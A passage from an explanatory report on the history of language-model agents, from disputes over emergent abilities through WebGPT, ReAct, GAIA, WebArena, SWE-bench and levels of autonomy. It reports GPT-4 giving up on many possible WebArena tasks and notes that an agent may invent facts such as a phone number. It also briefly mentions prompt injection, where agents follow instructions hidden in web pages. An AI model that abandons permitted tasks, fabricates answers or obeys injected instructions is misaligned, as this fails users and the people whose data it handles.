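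The largest figure for computation is about 28,000 times the smallest, so language models do not become generally able at any single size. The scale needed for a given ability is not fixed either. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM succeeded on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did no better than chance, perhaps because its training data was better. Training on instructions at first helped only models of about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it to work at 11 billion with a different architecture.

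Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how hard these rises were to foresee. GPT-3 scored at chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was that it reads text in only one direction. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the one-directional design by being larger.

Wei and colleagues' definition does not require a score to rise quickly. GPT-3's three-digit addition qualifies, but Brown and colleagues tested no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the score could have risen gradually across that gap.

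### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start with a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$. If a test gives credit only when all $k$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

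$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{k}$$

The rows below are for an answer ten tokens long. Under this formula, the loss halves each time the model grows by a certain factor, so each row represents a model larger than the last by roughly the same factor.

| Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.01% | 5.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 1% | 3.6 |
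| 0.22 | 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply, although nothing unusual has happened to the model. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors but triples the perfect answers.

The contrast is sharper on a small test of only 100 questions, where the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all. Treating errors as independent is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake in a sum can cause another.

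They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire both skills suddenly when scored by exact match. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the models improved smoothly. When the researchers went back to exact match with many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

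They also re-examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and a major source of Wei and colleagues' examples. If the jumps were a property of the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric, but at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of them. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that awards one point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The jumps that the model LaMDA had shown under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

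The number of comparisons is another problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations. A few of these will look like sudden jumps by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. A similar jump appeared with handwritten characters when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

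The image experiments prove that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but they cannot show that every reported jump arose this way. The paper states that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI, an institute at his university, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

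Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact match might hide gradual improvement on long answers. They had also measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still at chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because many of their examples were classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, not a chain of tokens in which errors could multiply.

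### Whether the smooth metric is the right one

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but question its importance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they point out that in many practical settings the measure people care about is itself all-or-nothing. An invoice for £9,412 instead of £1,412 has only one wrong digit, but the customer will not accept it as mostly right. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study of whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

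This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it is not evidence that abilities jump suddenly. It amounts to the practical-threshold account, in which the model improved gradually and only the value of its answers changed quickly.

A stronger objection is that some score curves bend even under smooth metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against loss rather than size. Small models trained for a long time scored about the same as large ones trained briefly if their loss was the same.

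On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Models stayed at chance on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The question format can't fully explain the delay, because the reading test RACE also used multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and scores on it improved without a delay. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from high-school, university and professional courses.

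They repeated the analysis of the two exams using smooth metrics, and the bend remained. On MMLU, the probability a model gave the correct option also began to rise only after the loss had passed the threshold.

The Brier score did improve before then, but Du and colleagues explain why this can be misleading. For a question with four options, it adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that confidently picks an option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, an average of 1.5. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, it scores 0.75:

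$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The score has halved, but the model still cannot identify the correct answers. Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score may also have come without any gain in identifying correct answers, so the disappearance of its jumps is weaker evidence than it first appears.

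Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still rose late when measured with a smooth, probability-based metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore works well for arithmetic but less well for hard multiple-choice exams.

Du and colleagues found, however, that scores rose gradually as the loss fell below the threshold, not in a sudden leap. The ability was still unpredictable in Wei and colleagues' sense, because a forecaster who looked only at models with losses above the threshold would have missed the coming rise. The evidence for this gradual rise comes mainly from three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models never got beyond chance on those four tests. The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and their way of dividing text into tokens, so it can't be compared with another developer's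 loss.

### Different luck, different abilities

Most charts of ability against size show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. But every training run involves chance, since the software sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed, to see how much chance matters.

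In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models either handled the longer sums or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see a smooth trend or a sudden leap, depending on the random seeds.

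There was a real threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers succeeded, and at three a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. But most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so the point where a published curve rises sharply may be a poor guide to how large a model has to be.

The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. Zhao and colleagues agree with proponents of emergence on this point, because each model had either learned the skill or not. They disagree about the role of size, which in their account changes the odds of learning a skill long before success becomes certain.

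Testing this on a large language model would have meant training it dozens of times, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the final attention layer and the output layer, and retrained each from 80 different starting points. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, the smaller model's results again split into two groups, one scoring near zero on the exam and the other 25 percent or more. The larger model consistently scored around or above 25 percent.

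Random guessing among four options earns 25 percent, so a score near zero means that the model failed to reply with one of the permitted options. Much of this split therefore reflected whether models could answer in the required format, which a user who looked only at the scores could mistake for a difference in knowledge.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked inside the network for the moment of learning, using five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. Attention is the part of a network that draws on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns they required.

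Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that could explain why the loss stays smooth while this happens. It holds that language consists of many small skills, which networks learn one at a time, and that larger networks learn more of them. The loss averages over all the text in the training data, so a single new skill barely changes it. Scores on a test that needs a particular combination of skills may stay at chance until the model has learned them all. If this is right, both sides have described the same process, but one looked at the average across skills and the other at individual skills. However, these experiments used models far smaller than any commercial assistant, and nobody has trained 200 copies of a frontier model to check whether the results hold there.

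### Predicting a rise before it happens

Once some models score above chance on a test, researchers can predict the scores of larger ones quite well, but this is much harder when every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues got some information out of such models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss than models that were only given examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models scored above chance.

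They described the rise with a bent line:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - \ell,\, 0) + B$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins, and $A$ is how steeply the score then rises. The aim is to find $E$ for ordinary prompting before any model has reached that loss.

1. Take a series of models that still score at chance when prompted. Saved copies from different points in a single training run will do.
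2. Fine-tune each of them on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. Fit a curve that describes how $E$ moves as the amount of data shrinks.
4. Extend the curve to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt, and read off the predicted $E$.

They tried this on four standard tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, with open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In the best cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear.

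Predicting abilities across a fourfold increase in computation is useful but limited. Training GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as training the 13-billion-parameter version, so a developer with only the smaller models could not have relied on this method to predict GPT-3's abilities. Snell and colleagues also chose tests on which larger models had already succeeded. This let them check their predictions, but predicting an ability that no model has yet shown is harder.

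A model that seems unable to do a task may begin doing it after fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples, so part of what looks like a new ability is a change in how easily a prompt can elicit it. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), go further and attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) combined with memory and knowledge of language. That would reduce many puzzles to one, but it would still leave open why in-context learning, which itself improves with model size, becomes good enough when it does. In Snell and colleagues' results, fine-tuning moved the bend to weaker models but did not remove it.

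### From short answers to long tasks

Almost all this evidence comes from tasks that a model completes in a single reply. No ability in Wei and colleagues' list requires a model to use tools in a loop, notice an error and try again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and even its examples are multi-step reasoning, translation and specialised coding tasks. The evidence therefore can't directly show whether agents arrived through a sudden jump.

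It does weaken one common argument that they did. An agent's success rate usually counts each job as all or nothing. In the invoice program, for example, the failing test either passes at the end or does not. If every step of a job has to go right, small gains per step can produce a steep rise in finished jobs, just as they raised ten-token answers from 11 to 60 percent. Such a rise is therefore expected from gradual progress and isn't by itself evidence of anything more abrupt.

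The comparison is imperfect because a wrong digit in a finished answer stays wrong, while an agent can run the test, read the error and repair its mistake. When it does, multiplying the odds for each step underestimates the agent's chance of success. Recovering from mistakes could also be a skill that a model either has or lacks, as long sums were for Zhao and colleagues' models. Two companies might then train models of the same size and cost, and only one of them would get a dependable agent. Nobody has shown this for agents, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments luck mattered less once models were well above the minimum size.

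Wei and colleagues compared smaller models with larger ones, but much of the progress in agents has since come from further training of models whose size hardly changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) already applies the term "emergent abilities" to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Further training calls for the same precautions as changes in size: several measurements along the way, enough test tasks to tell a very low score from zero, and a scale on which weak models can score above zero. Time horizon meets the last condition better than a pass rate on hard tasks, because a weak agent gets a short horizon instead of a zero.

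## The first tool-using agents and why they fell short, 2021–2024

A language model produces only text, so it can act only through a scaffold that carries out the requests it writes, in the loop described earlier for the 2025 Codex. The model must write each request in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise. It learns this format from training, examples or a description in the prompt.

If the model writes that it will search the web but leaves out the search command, no search runs. Developers had models using tools through such commands by 2021, but over the next three years their agents failed at most of the realistic tasks researchers gave them.

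### WebGPT: training a model to browse

OpenAI's WebGPT was one of the first tool-using agents. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page. It had to reply with one command from a short list, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser carried out the command and produced a new summary, which was the model's only record of earlier steps. Any other text had no effect but still counted toward the limit on actions. At the end, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

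GPT-3 needed training to use this browser because the commands were new to it. OpenAI recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, and trained GPT-3 to predict the commands they chose. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, much as it did for InstructGPT. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest reward score.

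People preferred those answers to the ones written by the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. So in 2021 a model trained to use one tool could match people at one narrow job, at least as judged by readers of the final answer. WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, where 75 percent of its answers were true but only 54 percent were both true and informative. To teach the model to use a different tool, a developer would presumably have had to record new demonstrations.

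### One ReAct run, line by line

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed that a larger model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, could use tools without any such training. They put a few solved examples in its prompt instead. One of their tests was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The model could search for an article by title, look up a phrase within it, or finish with an answer. Before each command it wrote a "thought", a sentence or two of reasoning. A thought retrieves nothing, but it stays in the prompt and so affects what the model writes next.

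The researchers included a failed search in one of the examples they wrote to show the model what a run should look like. The question in that example is which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*.

1. **Thought:** the plan is to search for both titles and find out which film is about Finnish rock groups.
2. **Action:** search for "Adam Clayton Powell".
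3. **Observation:** the software finds no article with exactly that title. It returns an error, "Could not find [Adam Clayton Powell]", and a list of similar titles, one of which ends in "(film)".
4. **Thought:** the title ending in "(film)" is the one to search for.
5. **Action:** search for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)".
6. **Observation:** the software returns the start of the article, which describes a 1989 documentary about an African-American politician.
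7. **Thought:** this film is not about Finnish rock groups, so the answer must be the other one.
8. **Action:** finish with "The Saimaa Gesture".

In a real run, the model writes the thoughts and actions, and the software writes the observations. The model needs no special mechanism to recover from the error, because once the prompt contains a list of similar titles, a search for one of them is a likely continuation. Repeating the failed search is also likely, since text often contains repetition. The example never looks up *The Saimaa Gesture*, a shortcut that works only because the question guarantees that one of the two films is right.

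On HotpotQA, PaLM answered 27.4 percent of the questions correctly with ReAct, compared with 29.4 percent when it reasoned from memory without tools. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the wrong answers and found that invented facts caused 56 percent of the failures without tools but none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning caused 47 percent of ReAct's failures, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23 percent came from searches that returned nothing useful, a kind of failure that tool use introduced.

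ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71 percent of the games, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the improvement. It finds that performance on tasks like ALFWorld depends on how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and that changes as trivial as using synonyms can lower it. If that is right, ReAct's success in the game is weak evidence of how well a model would act in a situation that nobody had written an example for.

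### Toolformer and function calling

Both of these systems needed people to demonstrate how to use the tools. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) reduced that work to a handful of examples per tool and had the model produce the rest of its own training data. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and its tools were a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system.

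The method starts with ordinary web text. The model proposes places where a tool might help and writes a request at each one, and software runs all the requests. The researchers then keep a request only if

$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

$L^+$ is the model's prediction penalty on the next few words when it can see the request and its result. $L^-$ is the penalty without the result, and $\tau$ is a chosen cutoff. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence states that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 percent, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 5 percent without the calculator's output and 90 percent with it. The penalty on "29" falls from about 3.0 to 0.1, so the calculation is worth keeping. Finally, the researchers trained the model on the text with the useful requests and results left in.

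The strict filter, with a cutoff of 1.0, left about 61,000 Wikipedia searches but only 994 calculator uses. The trained model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at completing statements with a missing fact. But for 98 percent of those statements it used the question-answering system, which was itself a language model trained to answer factual questions, so much of its advantage came from the tool.

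Toolformer could determine when a tool would help, but it was not an agent in the sense used here. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one tool request per input to keep the model from making requests endlessly, so it couldn't search, read the result and search again.

In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API. A developer could send GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a description of the available functions in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. In the earlier invoice example, the description might list a function that runs a named test. The model could then return JSON naming the function and the test to run. As Willison explained at the time, the developer's own code runs the function and passes the result back, which makes this effectively a version of ReAct.

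Function calling improved reliability, because a scaffold that has to find commands in free text can fail over a missing bracket. The technology news site Tech.co described it as a "more reliable way" to connect the models to other software. But the new format did not help a model choose its next step, so a well-formed request could still be a bad one.

### AutoGPT and the GAIA test

AutoGPT, an open-source program, brought the loop to a wide audience in spring 2023. It was meant to pursue whatever goal a user typed in. The program prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, ran the command, added the result to the prompt and prompted GPT-4 again. Users soon complained that it kept repeating the same steps, as ReAct sometimes had.

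The clearest measurements of AutoGPT come from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test published that November. It has 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, because each answer takes several steps to find. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it took eight minutes and eight steps to find the answer, 90. Each question has one short correct answer, so software can mark the responses. The questions fall into three levels, based roughly on how many steps and tools they require.

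| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

Over all three levels, people scored 92 percent and GPT-4 with plugins scored about 15 percent. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web or read files. The 15 percent is generous for an agent, because the researchers picked the plugins they thought were best for each question. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, and its scores work out to about 5 percent overall, barely more than GPT-4 with no tools. It was also slower than a person, and it got only one of the 245 Level 2 questions right.

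Mialon and colleagues thought the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 might be partly to blame. One of them worked for AutoGPT, so they had little reason to want it to fail.

The human score is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the people who checked the questions, and the researchers repaired or discarded any question whose answer those people couldn't agree on. But this can't explain a gap of 77 points.

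Scores on GAIA rose quickly after that. By October 2024, according to *Long Term Memory* (2024), a system that combined two OpenAI models with four tools led with 40.5 percent on the 300 questions whose answers are secret, and it scored 46.1 percent on the smaller public set. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 64.8 percent on the public set for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models have probably passed that. Scores on the public set may be inflated, because its answers are online and a model may have seen them in training.

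### WebArena and SWE-bench

GAIA's questions require an agent to find information, but not to change anything. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested both in *WebArena*. They built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when a user last bought shampoo or posting a question in the right forum. When a task requires changing something on a website, a program checks the site's state afterwards, so the agent can take any route that works.

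The best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14.41 percent of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24 percent of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging just under two minutes per task. About half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving a distance instead of a time, or a name without the required email address.

GPT-4's score on WebArena depended heavily on one instruction. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the original prompt told the model to stop if it thought a task was one of these. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9 percent of the possible tasks. When the researchers removed it, the overall score rose from 11.70 to 14.41 percent, but the share of impossible tasks the model recognised fell from 78 to 44 percent. The published scores imply that only about 4 percent of the tasks were impossible, so missing more of them lowered the overall score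 very little. In real use, an agent that attempts an impossible task, for example by inventing a phone number it can't find, may well do more harm than one that gives up too early.

GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers had made many of the tasks by filling in the blanks of a template, and GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates they analyzed. It might copy one code project but fail when asked to copy all of a company's projects. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models particularly lacked the ability to explore a site actively and recover from failure.

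Later scores on WebArena are harder to interpret because researchers don't all use the same tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), for example, uses a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks because, it argues, many of the original ones cannot be done. It cites the human score of 78 percent as evidence, but this is weak support because many of the students' failures were slips.

*SWE-bench* tests the kind of work that coding agents now do. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had made to 12 popular Python projects, and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with tests. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its fix counts only if the tests for the problem pass and the older tests still do. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

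When the test launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the problems. Unlike the other two tests, this one had no human baseline, although a programmer had already solved every problem. A keyword search picked some files, and the model had to write the whole fix in one attempt without running anything, so it was not working as an agent.

With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half the cases. But even when the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the right files, it resolved only 4.8 percent of the issues, and when they cut those files down to the lines around the real fix, it resolved 5.9 percent. More context could also lower the score. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens made the search more likely to include the right files, yet Claude 2's score fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent.

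Current scores on this test usually refer to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of problems that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that were too specific. Later models score far higher than 1.96 percent on the revised set, but part of the difference comes from the better problems.

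### The same model with a better interface

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), some of whom had also created SWE-bench, then measured how much a model gains from a loop and from better tools. In *SWE-agent*, they kept the model fixed, mostly using GPT-4 Turbo, and compared three set-ups of the software around it on 300 of the SWE-bench problems.

| Set-up, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems resolved | Average cost of a success |
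|---|---|---|
| Files from a keyword search, one attempt | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Loop with the SWE-agent interface | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The loop alone made the model about four times as successful, and the new interface raised its success rate by another seven percentage points. The full system resolved 12.47 percent of all 2,294 problems, compared with 1.31 percent for the same model without a loop.

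Yang and colleagues designed the interface on the principle that models need different software from people. A person can ignore clutter on a screen, but every line of output takes up room in the model's prompt and may distract it. SWE-agent therefore shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time. A single command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If an edit would introduce a serious syntax error, the software rejects it and shows the model the error.

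The researchers tested these choices by changing one at a time. Removing the editing command lowered the score from 18.0 to 10.3 percent, removing the syntax check lowered it to 15.0 percent, and showing whole files lowered it to 12.7 percent. Surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, like those in ordinary code editors (12.0 percent), than with no special search tool (15.7 percent). It tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or room in the prompt. The smaller differences may be partly luck, since three percentage points is only nine problems.

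METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents, described earlier, found no statistically significant gain from improving the scaffold. Two differences help explain why SWE-agent's result was not the same. Even METR's simplest scaffold already had a loop, and more than half of SWE-agent's gain came from adding one. SWE-agent's interface could also work around GPT-4 Turbo's weakness at editing files, which would help less on a test made up of other tasks.

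Even with the interface, the agent often failed to recover from its mistakes. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2 percent. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

### Three diagnoses at the end of 2024

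Despite these gains, Willison (2024) wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, on the last day of that year, that agents "still haven't really happened yet" and always seemed to be "coming soon". He was partly complaining about the term "agents", for which he had collected 211 definitions. This is only one observer's opinion. But the leading score on GAIA had almost tripled over the previous year, and we would expect such progress to bring no matching change in how useful people found agents if their ability was still below a practical threshold.

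People who agreed that agents were falling short could still disagree about why. One possible cause was that the models were too weak. Zhou and colleagues thought they lacked the ability to explore and recover from errors. Yang and colleagues found that several other models did poorly in SWE-agent, and many had the more basic problem that they could not take in enough text. Llama 3 had room for only about 8,000 tokens, which a few steps of reading code can fill.

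Willison described a different weakness, which he called gullibility. Models tend to believe what they read, so an agent that books travel or does research can't be trusted to tell truth from fiction. It may also follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, a problem known as prompt injection. GAIA, WebArena and SWE-bench were not designed to test for this, so an agent could have scored well on all three and still been unsafe to give unsupervised access to someone's email.

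Another possibility was that the models were good enough but the scaffolds were poor. SWE-agent is the best evidence for this, but it also shows the limits of that explanation. About half of its failures were fixes that didn't solve the problem or were too narrow, which better tools for viewing and editing files would not obviously prevent. Another 23 percent of the failures came from a series of failed edits. If a perfect editor had turned all of these into successes, the score would have risen from 18 to about 37 percent, still far too low for someone to rely on the agent.

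The remaining explanation was that nobody had properly trained the models to act. GPT-4 had learned from text and from people's judgements of its replies, but inside a scaffold it had to do something quite different. Training on finished work apparently didn't teach models to act either. Jimenez and colleagues trained two small open models on thousands of real problems paired with their fixes, and each resolved only 0.70 percent of SWE-bench. The training examples showed the final change to the code, but none of the searching, testing and correcting that led to it.

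Yao and colleagues had more promising results in 2022, when they collected 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer and trained smaller versions of PaLM on every step of those runs. This training moved ReAct from the worst of the four methods they tried on those models to the best. On HotpotQA, where the models looked up answers in Wikipedia, the trained model with 8 billion parameters beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the one with 540 billion. On this task, training on a few thousand examples improved results more than an eightfold increase in size did. They suggested training on many more tasks and combining the method with reinforcement learning.

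## Attempts to define levels of autonomy, 2023–2026

By the end of 2024, "agent" had more than 200 definitions, so people could easily disagree about whether agents had arrived. Several groups replaced that yes-or-no question with a scale of autonomy.

Definitions of AI autonomy levels were usually modeled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe its six levels. At level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 adds one automated aid and level 2 combines several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions while a driver stands ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver in those conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the general idea to an earlier ten-level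 scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the driving levels depend on how limited the car's surroundings are, who is responsible for the driving, and how much a person oversees it. These three factors fit on one scale fairly well because the task is always driving. Language models do many different tasks, and the people who designed scales for them chose different things to measure.

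### Levels of ability

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed two scales. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The first scale compares a system's ability with people's. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as emerging, because it was competent only at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code.

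Their second scale measures autonomy by how a person and a system divide the work. For each level, they predicted how capable a general-purpose system must be before people are likely to use it that way successfully.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | General ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | None; a competent single-purpose system is enough |
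| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person invokes it | Emerging |
| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals and agree on goals | Competent |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or superhuman |

This is a threshold claim, since each new use becomes practical at some level of ability. Morris and colleagues supported it with examples rather than measurements. They also suspected that levels 3 to 5 would take more than skill at the task, and may work well only if the system can tell when to ask a person for help. GPT-4 did badly at a similar judgment on WebArena, where it often gave up on tasks that were possible.

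"Agent" in this table means much more than a model that runs tools in a loop. OpenAI's 2025 Codex works alone for up to half an hour before a person reviews the result. It could count as a consultant, because it starts only when given a task, or as an expert, because it then leads the work.

OpenAI presented its own five levels to employees in July 2024, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help invent things) and organizations (AI that can do the work of an organization). OpenAI placed itself at level 1 but close to level 2, which meant solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The levels describe kinds of work, not how closely people supervise it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) said that neither OpenAI's levels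 nor Google's five mention AI acting without human direction. This is true of Google's ability scale, but the same paper also has a separate autonomy scale.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the levels as a sequence. In September 2024, he said that o1, a model trained to reason before answering, was taking the company to the beginning of the second level, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports that he thought such models would make agents possible, and that agents would then lead to innovators.

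*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's five levels are separate applications with no obvious order. Many people who can't solve doctoral-level problems still act independently, and organizations without any PhDs run grocery stores and taxi companies. An AI might therefore do the work of an organization before it could invent anything.

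The history of agents partly supports this objection. OpenAI's document defined agents as systems that can take actions. WebGPT did that in 2021, a year before ChatGPT gave the public a level 1 product. Bloomberg's description is much stricter: agents spend several days acting for a user. Even the 2025 Codex falls short of that. Whether agents came before or after chatbots and reasoners therefore depends on the definition.

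The levels were supposed to track progress towards AGI, but they evidently did not provide a test that could settle whether it had been reached. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

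### Control of the program

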